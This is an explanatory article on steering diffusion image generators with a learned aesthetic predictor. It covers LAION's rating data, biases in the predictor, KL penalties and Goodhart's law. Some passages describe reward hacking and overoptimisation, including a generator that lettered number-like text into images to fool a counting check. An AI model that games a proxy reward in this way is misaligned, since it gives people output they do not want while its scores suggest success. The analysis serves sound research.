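# Optimising an image generator against a learned aesthetic predictor

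## The predictor, the generator and the preference between them

An aesthetic predictor is a small model that takes an image and estimates, as a number, how good people will think it looks. It learns from images that people have rated. An image generator is a much larger model that makes pictures, usually from a written prompt. Because the predictor can score any picture quickly and with little compute, engineers use it to adjust the generator, its inputs or its sampling so that the score rises.

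The people who refine a generator want more beautiful images, nicer composition and more expressive lighting. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can write those wishes down as a function for a computer to optimise. A predictor's score appeals as a substitute because a computer can optimise it, but doing so raises the score whether or not people like the images more.

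### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators today are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces them through the opposite process, which adds noise to a real image a little at a time until only noise remains. That process needs no learning, but the model must learn to reverse it. In training, a neural network receives images with varying amounts of noise mixed in, together with their captions, and learns to estimate the original images.

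Making a new picture then goes as follows:

1. The sampler draws a grid of random numbers, which is pure noise.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and the network receives this list at every step.
3. The network estimates which way to move the noisy picture so that it comes closer to the clean images that could lie behind it, given the prompt.
4. The sampler moves the picture a short way in that direction, which leaves it slightly less noisy, and goes back to step 3.

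The experiments described here typically use forty or fifty rounds. In the notation of McAllister and colleagues, one round is x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} − t_i) · v(x_i; t_i, c), where x_i is the current picture, c is the prompt, v is the network's output, and t is the noise level, which falls from 1 (all noise) to 0 (a finished image). The layout settles in the early rounds and the detail in the later ones.

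Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so it is best to think of a generator as a distribution over images. For the prompt "wolf", it can produce a vast number of wolves, some far more often than others. The generator before steering is called the base model. Steering shifts its distribution so that more of the possible starting noises produce high-scoring images.

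### From a picture to a score

The predictors that matter here work on an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what is in the image, rather than directly on pixels. The usual source of embeddings is CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training procedure. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. A batch of three images and their captions, for example, has nine possible pairings, of which three are right. Training pulls the embeddings of the three right pairs together and pushes those of the six wrong pairs apart. The embedding of a dog photograph therefore ends up closer to that of the words "a photo of a dog" than to that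 of "a photo of a cat".

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, not to judge beauty. Its embeddings still carry enough information to predict ratings, presumably because captions mention subject, medium and style. Captions seldom mention errors such as a hand with six fingers, so the embeddings may carry less information about them.

Fitting the predictor is the simple part. In the linear case, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant:

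score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈

The version of CLIP used here represents each image as 768 numbers, according to *aesthetic scorer*, a copy of one predictor's code. The standard way to choose the weights is to minimise the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The formula can then score any image, including images unlike those people rated.

The running example from here on is the LAION aesthetic predictor. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor to pick out the better-looking images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image-text pairs. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann tried more elaborate networks, some of which fitted the ratings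 slightly better, but kept a linear one because its ranking of the LAION images looked best by eye. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, and that subset was used in training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. The following year, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the same predictor to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 further. They generated batches of images, scored them with the predictor, and adjusted the generator to make high-scoring results more likely.

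A learned predictor in this second role is a reward model, whose score the optimisation tries to maximise. Because the predictor is linear, its weights define one direction in the space of embeddings, and the score rises for as long as the embedding moves that way. LAION used this idea in image search, where adding an "aesthetic embedding" to the embedding of a text query shifts the results towards better-looking pictures. Black and colleagues changed the generator itself, and its animal pictures went from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score over 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63.

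### Whose preference?

That gain of 0.68 is a gain in the predictor's output. To say what it is worth, one has to keep three quantities apart.

The **proxy score** is the predictor's output, used in place of people's own judgements. **True preference** is what the people concerned would choose if they saw the images. For a predictor, those people are first the raters, whose taste it is trained to reproduce. The **wider preference** is that of everyone who will eventually see the images, most of whom never rated anything.

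The proxy score can differ from the raters' preference because the predictor has learned that preference incorrectly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) paired images for the same prompts, one sound and the other with a visible structural flaw, and compared their scores. A CLIP-based aesthetic predictor scored the sound image higher in only 84 of 202 pairs, fewer than the 101 expected by chance. The pairs were designed to test one weakness, so the result doesn't estimate the predictor's accuracy on ordinary pictures. But optimising a generator to raise its score is quite likely to exploit that weakness.

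Even a predictor that matched its raters perfectly could misjudge the wider audience. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the LAION predictor's ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. They also ran the predictor over a large collection of paintings. It gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. Many people would agree with that ranking and many would think it absurd, but the score cannot reflect the second group's view.

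The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More ratings from the same people should bring the proxy score closer to their preferences, but won't reduce the difference between their preferences and everyone else's.

### How far the generator has moved

Comparing a steered generator with its base model also requires a measure of how much the generator has changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each image the steered generator produces, we divide the probability that the steered generator makes it by the probability that the base model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

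Suppose that, for "wolf", the base model makes nine photographs for every drawing, and the steered generator makes equal numbers of each. Suppose too that nothing else about the images has changed. Drawings have gone from a share of 0.1 to 0.5, photographs from 0.9 to 0.5, and the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

The result would be 0 if steering had changed nothing, and ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if the generator had ended up making only drawings. Real images vary in far more ways than this, but the same principle applies.

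KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. A shift of 0.51 nats from photographs to drawings is better or worse depending on which of the two people prefer. The same divergence can also have different effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

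### Two questions and three possible outcomes

The discussion below depends on whether people like images more when the predictor scores them higher. It also depends on whether the direction that raised the score still leads to images people like more beyond the labelled range, meaning the kinds of images and the ratings in the predictor's training data.

The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. Steering might produce more of the kind of image that raters had already scored highly, and people might well like the results. Extrapolation requires a gain in true preference from images outside the range that raters scored. A weighted sum is calculated the same way inside and outside that range, so one can't tell from the score when an image falls outside it.

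Black and colleagues steered their generator on prompts about 45 common animals, and the score also rose for other animals and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects. The change in the generator therefore carried over to new prompts, which is easy to mistake for extrapolation. A rising score cannot establish whether people would agree with it.

On a hypothetical graph plotted against the amount of steering, the proxy score climbs steadily. A second curve shows true preference as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which people choose the steered image over one from the base model. It starts at 50%, because without steering both images come from the same generator. After that it can keep climbing, level off or turn down. The figures below are invented to show the shapes of the curves.

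| Amount of steering | Proxy score | Win rate if the gain continues | Win rate if it levels off | Win rate if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mild | 6.3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate | 6.6 | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| Strong | 6.9 | 74% | 64% | 35% |

The proxy score is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The row for mild steering is probably more important, because it shows that people prefer the steered images by the same margin in every case. A successful test at mild steering is therefore poor evidence about what strong steering will do.

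Overoptimisation means optimising past the point where true preference starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model as the judge, trained smaller predictors on its choices, and optimised against those. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. This result comes from text and a simulated judge, so it does not show when preference starts to fall for images.

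For images, there is cruder evidence that continued optimisation eventually makes the pictures worse. Black and colleagues report on their project page that, on every objective they tried, optimising for the reward ended up destroying all meaningful content in the generator's pictures. With optimisation that strong and nothing to restrain it, a decline seems very likely. The open question is how much the pictures really improve before it begins.

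Reward hacking is related to overoptimisation, and authors often use the two terms interchangeably. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for instance, defines reward hacking as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse, which describes overoptimisation. It is more useful to reserve "reward hacking" for the means, raising the proxy score through features that people do not value. For example, Black and colleagues rewarded their generator for showing the right number of animals, using a vision-language model (a model that describes images in words) to check the result. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" lettered above eight turtles.

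Hacking of this kind can begin long before true preference falls, because real improvements elsewhere in the image may outweigh its effect for a while. The models of 2023 did not eliminate the problem, and *PAST* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models more efficient, still lists it as unresolved for generators that learn from a reward.

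## Finding the range in which the predictor can be trusted

An engineer can learn a good deal about a predictor's limits before optimising a generator against it. The labels are the place to start, because they are the predictor's only source of information about what people like.

### What people labelled

Published accounts of the LAION predictor's training data differ. Black and colleagues report that it was trained on 176,000 human ratings. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes a generator from the Chinese company Baidu, traces the data to communities that share AI-generated pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) lists the predictor among models that were not trained on human preference data.

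Schuhmann's published account settles most of this. The first version of the predictor was trained on only 5,000 rated images. The second version, which he used to sort the web images, was trained on three collections combined. Taylor and colleagues tracked down all three and describe them as follows.

| Collection | Contents | Images | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Contest photographs | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography site |
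| SAC | AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | Logos from the web | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The figure of 176,000 counts only the ratings in SAC. Biderman gives the same number for that collection in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, and it matches an average of 1.2 ratings for each of the 146,372 images. Black and colleagues and Baidu's report therefore left out the photographs, which make up 60% of the training images. The claim that the predictor didn't learn from human preferences is wrong, because people supplied every label. The sources also disagree on the number of logos, which Schuhmann puts at 15,000, but logos are a small part of the whole on either count.

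The collections don't all measure the same thing. Schuhmann's question about how much people like an image fits SAC and the logos, but the photographers were voting on entries to themed contests. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) found in *AVA* that the theme affected the votes. Entries to "Despair" averaged 4.79 and entries to "Fear" 4.80, among the lowest of all the contests. The predictor isn't given the theme, so it may have learned to score gloomy pictures lower in general.

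For pushing the score upwards, the spread of the labels matters more than their number. In AVA, 99.77% of the photographs have an average score between 2 and 8, leaving fewer than 600 outside that range. Across the contest site, the averages cluster around 5.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging causes much of this clustering, since two hundred voters hardly ever agree on a 10. Most labels in SAC and the logos are one person's vote, which can easily be a 10.

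Most of the 9s and 10s in the training data therefore probably came from a single AI enthusiast rating a generated picture or a logo. This fits with Black and colleagues' remark that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork. It may also help explain why their steered images of wolves changed from photographs to drawings.

Single votes are noisy as well. Suppose people's ratings of one picture have a variance of 2, which is within the range Murray and colleagues report. A single rating then typically differs from the picture's true average by about 1.4 points, and the mean of 210 ratings by about 0.1. The SAC votes also come mostly from fifty volunteers, who gave 87.4% of them according to Taylor and colleagues.

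Even in AVA, with its hundreds of votes, photographs with averages above 6.6 or below 4.5 tended to divide voters more than those in the middle. Among photographs with similar averages, the ones that divided voters were more often unconventional in subject or technique. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, and the comments suggest that many voters found it funny while others may have found it rude. The LAION predictor was trained only on averages, so it cannot distinguish a picture like that from one that everybody finds passable.

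The scores in Schuhmann's subsets are the predictor's own output, not human labels. The subsets contain 12 million web images with scores of 6 or more and 625,000 with scores of 6.5 or more. Schuhmann sorted 2.37 billion images, so only about one in 3,800 reached 6.5. The wolf images of Black and colleagues started at 5.95, near the top half per cent of that collection, and ended at 6.63.

### Five layers that make one straight line

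Descriptions of the model differ too. Taylor and colleagues call it a multi-layer perceptron, which is normally non-linear, while Black and colleagues call it linear. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a version of the predictor in an open library of image-quality measures, shows why both descriptions exist. The model's five layers convert the embedding's 768 numbers to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1.

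Normally an activation function stands between the layers, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Here the programmer has switched off those lines. Without them, two layers in a row reduce to one:

W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again a matrix times the embedding plus a constant, and the same step removes the other layers. The network stores about 928,000 parameters, but 768 weights and one constant could compute the same output. The default weights file is named "sac+logos+ava1-l14-linearMSE", which confirms the three collections and the linear fit.

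However, other versions of the predictor are in circulation. In *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, the Hugging Face user camenduru hosts a ReLU version and a linear one whose name includes only AVA and the logos. A predictor trained without SAC was not trained on AI-generated pictures, so its labels cover quite a different range of images. Anyone who steers a generator with "the LAION predictor" should check which file the code loads.

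The code also rescales every embedding to length 1 before scoring it. The score then depends only on the angle θ between the embedding and the weights:

score = b + ‖w‖ cos θ

The score has a maximum of b + ‖w‖, reached when the embedding points in the same direction as the weights. The code doesn't keep this maximum at or below 10, and there is no reason to expect any labelled image to come near it. The formula also can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If the raters liked some drama in the lighting but disliked a lot of it, the predictor could only learn that more drama is better or that less is better.

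### How often the score agrees with people

Researchers usually test a predictor by asking people which of two images for the same prompt they prefer, then checking whether the predictor scores that image higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran this test in 2023 when they introduced ImageReward, a reward model trained on human rankings. CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt agreed with people on about 55% of pairs, the LAION predictor on 57%, and BLIP, another model that relates images to text, on 58%. ImageReward reached 65%, which is about how often the annotators agreed with one another.

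The LAION predictor's result of 57% may understate how well it judges looks, because the annotators were also judging whether each image matched its prompt, which the predictor never receives. It might do better on pairs that match their prompts equally well and differ only in looks. ImageReward had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of annotations as those in the test. Its score is therefore a fair estimate for similar images, but probably too high for images from a generator made years later.

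*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes a more recent comparison, which shows more about how predictors score different kinds of image. Baidu's engineers tested several predictors on a mixture of professional photographs, casual snapshots, black-and-white pictures and anime, and found that LAION's predictor scored anime and snapshots disproportionately high. They attribute this to training data from AI-art communities, which could explain the high scores for anime but hardly those for snapshots. They were also presenting their own predictor, trained on their annotators' labels, so "disproportionately high" partly means higher than those annotators would have scored the images. Still, a generator optimised against LAION's predictor could quite plausibly drift towards anime even when users ask for photographs.

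Accuracy depends heavily on which image pairs are in the test. A predictor of this type did worse than guessing on the pairs that Hong and colleagues built around malformed objects. An average over all pairs hides such differences and is least informative about the images that steering is meant to produce.

Suppose a predictor is right 65% of the time on a test set of 10,000 pairs, and in 100 of those pairs both images come from the top 1% of scores. If its accuracy were 50% on those 100 pairs and 65% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 64.85%, a difference too small to notice. But after steering, nearly all the generator's output might resemble those 100 pairs, and the predictor would be no better than chance at picking the images people prefer.

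Calculating accuracy separately for each band of scores shows where the predictor can be trusted, but the top band needs many more pairs than an ordinary test set supplies. An accuracy of 60% measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell from guessing. With 600 pairs, the standard error falls to 2 points. In small experiments with pictures of buildings, the LAION scores only partly matched how much people liked the pictures, with disparities particularly at the extremes.

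### What else raises the score

A predictor's scores can match people's judgements more often than chance and still be high for things those people never meant to reward. The audit by Taylor and colleagues covered 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian art reached that level. In a separate collection of mostly modern painting, cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

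Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score favours realism and western art. The evidence for realism is strong, but they acknowledge that a preference for western art is harder to separate from a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art is western but consists largely of sculpture and vases, and it had the lowest median score of any department, at 4.29. The audit also had no human ratings of the same works, so it shows what the predictor favours but not where its raters would disagree with it.

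Who appears in the picture also seems to matter. Among LAION's web images, those whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or more, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This is a correlation between captions and scores, and it may arise because portraits of women are more common on the photographers' websites that supply many of the high-scoring images.

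In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when images are optimised for scores like these. They used three generators that make a picture in a single step. For each picture, they kept the generator fixed and adjusted only the starting noise over 100 rounds to raise the score. They did this with the LAION predictor, CLIP, ImageReward and two other reward models, PickScore and HPS, which learned from human choices between images.

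One set of prompts described full-body photographs of people in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. An automatic classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, though none of the prompts were sexual. Optimising for the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on one of the three generators.

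In another experiment, the researchers searched for starting noise that made a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" produce, for example, an Asian woman. They covered fifteen occupations, four racial groups and two genders, then raised the score and checked how the person in the image was classified. Of the images that began with a non-White person, 89.2% were classified as White after optimisation under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. The overwhelming majority of images that began with a White person still showed one.

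To see where the shift came from, they also scored matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender) + error

If a reward model measured only quality, the coefficients on race and gender should be close to zero. HPS and ImageReward instead ranked images of White people highest and of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the models gave higher scores when the person's gender matched that of most people in the job in the United States. This part of the audit left out the LAION predictor and added VQAScore, which checks an image against its prompt. The LAION predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't reproduce the occupation effect from it, but it could still favour one group over another.

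Two features of the design are reasons for caution about the exact percentages. The researchers assigned a race to each image by how close its CLIP embedding was to those of portraits whose subjects had stated their own race. HPS is a modified CLIP, so raising an image's HPS score may change the race this method assigns before a human viewer would notice a difference. The researchers also multiplied each model's score by a different constant, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, so a comparison between models partly reflects how strongly each one influenced the images. Neither point explains why the changes went so consistently in one direction.

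A more general difficulty is that images of different people usually differ in other ways too. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention differences in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds within their matched sets. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces, ImageReward less than others. The paper acknowledges that some of the edits to the faces may simply have produced higher-quality images. It used the LAION predictor as a control that was supposedly free of human preferences, but the three collections of ratings show that it is not.

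*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examines LAION's predictor and three others by separating, within a single image, the effect of the person's group from that of the picture's fidelity. As its title indicates, it attributes the preference to fidelity. If that is right, part of the gap in scores between groups comes from how well image models render each group. An engineer repairing the predictor would need to know which explanation is correct, but an optimiser exploits the gap either way.

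It is easy to check one's own predictor for such preferences. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) describes a method that involves generating images from a sentence such as "a [group] [woman or man] is baking", changing one word at a time, and comparing the average scores. The same method works for colour, style and subject. Suppose that changing "photo" to "watercolour" adds 0.4 to the average score, and steering later adds 0.7. More than half of the gain from steering could then come from a change of medium, which the user could have had by typing a different word.

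### Marking where the labels run out

One plot can show how much of the generator's current output the labels cover. The thresholds below are meant only as reasonable starting points.

1. Run all the labelled images through CLIP and the predictor. For each one, keep the embedding, the predicted score, the human rating and the number of votes.
2. Generate images from the base model with the prompts intended for steering, perhaps fifty for each prompt, and calculate their embeddings and scores.
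3. Measure how far each generated image lies from the labelled ones. With embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance between two images is d = 1 − e·e′. Averaging over the ten nearest labelled images makes the result less dependent on one lucky match.
4. Measure the labelled images in the same way, leaving each one out of its own comparison. Note the distance within which 95% of them fall.
5. Plot both sets of images, with the predicted score along the horizontal axis and the distance up the vertical one. Draw a horizontal line at the distance from step 4, and a vertical line at the score above which fewer than 200 labelled images remain.

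The horizontal axis has to show predicted scores for both sets, because predictions vary less than the ratings they are fitted to. In a least-squares fit, the variance of the predictions equals the variance of the ratings times the share that the predictor explains. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the predictor explains 40% of their variance, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.95. A predicted 7 is then much rarer than a 7 from a person, so comparing ratings with predictions would make the labels seem to cover a wider range of scores than they do.

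Images below the horizontal line and to the left of the vertical one have labelled neighbours and ordinary scores. To the right of the vertical line, the images may be of a familiar kind, but few labelled examples scored that high. Above the horizontal line are images of a kind that hardly anyone rated, so even an average score there is a guess. For the wolves, it would be useful to compare the drawings at 6.63 with the rated artwork in SAC.

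Colouring the labelled points by collection is helpful because a region that rests on single votes from SAC gives weaker support than one full of AVA photographs. Comparing the human ratings with the predictions in the last few bands before the vertical line also helps. If the ratings there are lower on average, the predictor already scores images too high within the labelled range.

The distances reflect only what CLIP captures, so an image with a malformed hand can lie very close to one with a normal hand. Being inside both lines is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting the predictor. The plot gives clearer evidence about images outside the lines. If many of the base model's own images already lie there, the existing labels give little support for steering on those prompts, and people should rate a sample of those images before steering begins.

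## Why the score can rise after preference has stopped

A linear predictor can't represent a liking for moderation, and this alone can separate the score from what people want. Take the drama of the lighting again, and let x measure it on an arbitrary scale that starts at 0 for flat light. In this invented example, people's true preference for a picture is

preference = 6x − x²

They like more drama up to x = 3 and less beyond that. The raters have seen pictures only at x = 0, 1 and 2, and their labels are 0, 5 and 8. The straight line with the smallest squared error is

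score = 0.33 + 4x

| Drama, x | Rated? | True preference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Yes | 5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | No | 9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | No | 8 | 16.3 |
| 5 | No | 5 | 20.3 |

The line misses each label by less than 0.7 and explains 98% of their variance, so a test on more pictures from the same range would show only small errors. Moving beyond that range to x = 3 brings a real gain, because people like the picture more than any the raters saw. However, from x = 2 to x = 3 the score rises by 4 and preference by only 1. At x = 5, preference has dropped back to 5, the same as at x = 1, but the score has reached 20.3 because it keeps rising at the same rate after preference starts to fall.

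The labels hint at the bend, because preference rises by 5 from the first picture to the second but by only 3 from the second to the third. A predictor that could fit a parabola would recover the true curve exactly from these three points. Real labels are noisy, though. If each were a single vote with a variance of 2, the difference between the two rises would have a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, while the true difference is 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about fifty pictures at each point.

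### What a penalty on distance does

Engineers often restrain steering by penalising distance from the base model. The steered generator then maximises

J(p) = (average score under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution of pictures, p is the steered generator's, s(x) is the score of picture x, and β is the number of points the penalty deducts from the score per nat. The ideal result of such a penalty can be derived algebraically, but how well it works in real training is an empirical question.

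1. In symbols, KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of ln[p(x) / p₀(x)] over pictures from p.
2. The score can go inside the same logarithm, because s(x) = β · ln exp(s(x)/β). The objective becomes −β times the average of ln[p(x) / (p₀(x) · exp(s(x)/β))].
3. The product p₀(x) · exp(s(x)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all pictures. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p*, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).
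4. Only the last term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = p*.

The optimum is therefore

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z

Exponential tilting multiplies each picture's base density by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat this as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

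Suppose x is normally distributed across the base model's pictures, with mean 1 and variance 1. Multiplying this distribution by exp(4x/β) moves its mean to 1 + 4/β and does not change its variance. The KL divergence is half the square of this shift. When the mean is μ, the average preference is 6μ − μ² − 1, where the final 1 comes from the variance.

| β | Mean of x | KL (nats) | Pictures beyond x = 2 | Average score | Average preference |
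|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0 | 16% | 4.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 8.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 84% | 12.3 | 8 |
| 1.33 | 4 | 4.5 | 98% | 16.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 99.9% | 20.3 | 4 |

Setting β to 2 doubles the average preference, but lowering it to 1 removes the whole gain. At the best setting, 84% of the pictures have more drama than anything the raters saw, so an engineer who kept the pictures within the labelled range would have lost part of the improvement. But the formula doesn't identify β = 2 as the best setting. The KL divergence measures how unusual the pictures are for the base model, which needn't match how far they are from the labelled pictures.

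The penalty can also permit large changes in how likely an image is. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies the same optimum to text-to-image models, with a reward of 1 for correct images and 0 for wrong ones. It points out that the optimum can't contain an image the base model could never produce, but that this means little for models that give every image some probability. The more useful limit is that no image becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, which is a factor of 7.4 when β = 0.5. For a score that varies over R points, the same reasoning gives exp(R/β), so a range of 5 points with the same β would allow a factor of about 22,000. Something the base model almost never makes could then become common.

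The overshoot in the table occurs because the score lacks the bend that true preference has, not because of optimisation as such. *WTF?!* (2026), a paper on steering generators, calculates the exact tilt of a bell curve under a reward with a peak. If we apply that calculation here, with true preference in place of the score, the mean of x is (1 + 6/β) / (1 + 2/β). This is 2 for β = 2 and 2.9 for β = 0.1, and it never passes 3 however small β becomes. The pictures still become more alike as β falls, because the variance, 1 / (1 + 2/β), shrinks.

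### Directions that people don't care about

Fitting a predictor to noisy labels gives almost every number in an embedding some weight, whether or not it relates to taste. Suppose the predictor puts a weight of 4 on dramatic lighting and a weight of 0.2, a twentieth as much, on each of 400 features people don't care about, such as tiny changes in grain.

Steepest ascent changes every feature in proportion to its weight, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights. A step of size η therefore moves the drama by 4η and each irrelevant feature by 0.2η. The score rises by

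4 × 4η + 400 × 0.2 × 0.2η = 16η + 16η

Half the gain in score comes from features that nobody cares about. With η = 0.5, the drama of the lighting rises from 1 to 3, its best value, and each of the other 400 features moves by only 0.1. If all 401 features vary independently in the base model with a variance of 1, the change in lighting adds 2 nats of KL divergence from the base model and the other changes add another 2, so the total is twice what the improvement required.

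It is generous to assume that viewers are indifferent to the 400 small shifts. If each shift lowered preference by as little as 0.01, together they would lower it by 4 points and cancel the entire gain from better lighting. No single shift would be visible enough for a reviewer to object to it.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) include a similar problem in their theory of steering in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*. They assume that realistic data lie on a low-dimensional subspace, and that the true reward depends on position within that subspace, minus a penalty for distance from it. Labels on realistic images come only from inside the subspace, so they contain no information about the penalty. An optimiser that follows every weight in the predictor can therefore leave the subspace and incur a penalty the predictor never learned.

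### Why the real score has a ceiling

Unlike the invented line, which rises without limit, the LAION predictor's score has a maximum because the predictor works on embeddings of length 1. The squares of an embedding's numbers add up to 1, so a larger component along the weights leaves less of the squared length for all other directions. When the cosine between the embedding and the weights is 0.5, the component along the weights accounts for a quarter of the squared length, and at the maximum score it accounts for all of it.

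Only one embedding reaches the ceiling, so a picture there would have nothing in its embedding to identify its subject. A picture of a wolf and a picture of a cathedral could both reach it only if CLIP gave them the same embedding, and CLIP's training pushes pictures with different captions apart. There may be no picture that reaches the ceiling at all, because ordinary images occupy only part of the sphere of possible embeddings and the weights can point outside that part. A generator that got close would probably have lost the content of its prompts.

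The same geometry makes the score rise more slowly near its maximum. A one-degree turn towards the weights adds 0.017 times their length to the score when the angle is 80 degrees, but only 0.003 times when it is 10 degrees. If a score levels off during steering, this may be why, and preference may have started to fall long before.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistics that governments use for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

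**Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. An engineer who generates a hundred wolves and keeps the one with the highest score gets a good wolf on average, but part of its lead is a favourable error. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for normally distributed quality and noise. Each extra point of score is worth

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

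points of quality. In the example with 401 features, the lighting and the irrelevant features each contribute a variance of 16 to the score, so the fraction is 16/32. As long as preference follows the line, half the lead is real.

Noise of this sort makes the score too optimistic, but preference still rises whenever the score does, so the noise can't explain a fall in preference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form that seems easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. If every picture is equally noisy, however, the discount doesn't change their ranking, so the engineer still chooses the same wolf picture but lowers the estimate of how much people will like it.

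El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a noisy score depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the law weak when excessive optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. For example, a rare texture might appear in one picture in 10,000 and wrongly add 3 points to the score. It will hardly ever appear among ten pictures, but it almost certainly will among 100,000, and a picture that has it may then outscore much better ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, which seems right for images, since a predictor's errors surely depend on what is in the picture.

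**Extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes the pictures into a region where the old relationship between score and preference no longer holds. The worked example is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They mention a low-degree polynomial that fits because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, as when a straight line approximates a parabola between 0 and 2. In their other variety, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, viewers of a portrait might prefer more background blur until the blur reaches the face.

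A predictor can give weight to a feature that accompanies quality in the labelled images but doesn't cause it. For example, skilled painters tend to sign their work. If raters prefer skilled paintings, the predictor can learn to give weight to signatures, and a generator optimised against it will put a scrawl in the corner of every picture. More ratings of the same kind won't correct this, because signed paintings are better on average. Correcting it requires raters to compare the same picture with and without the signature.

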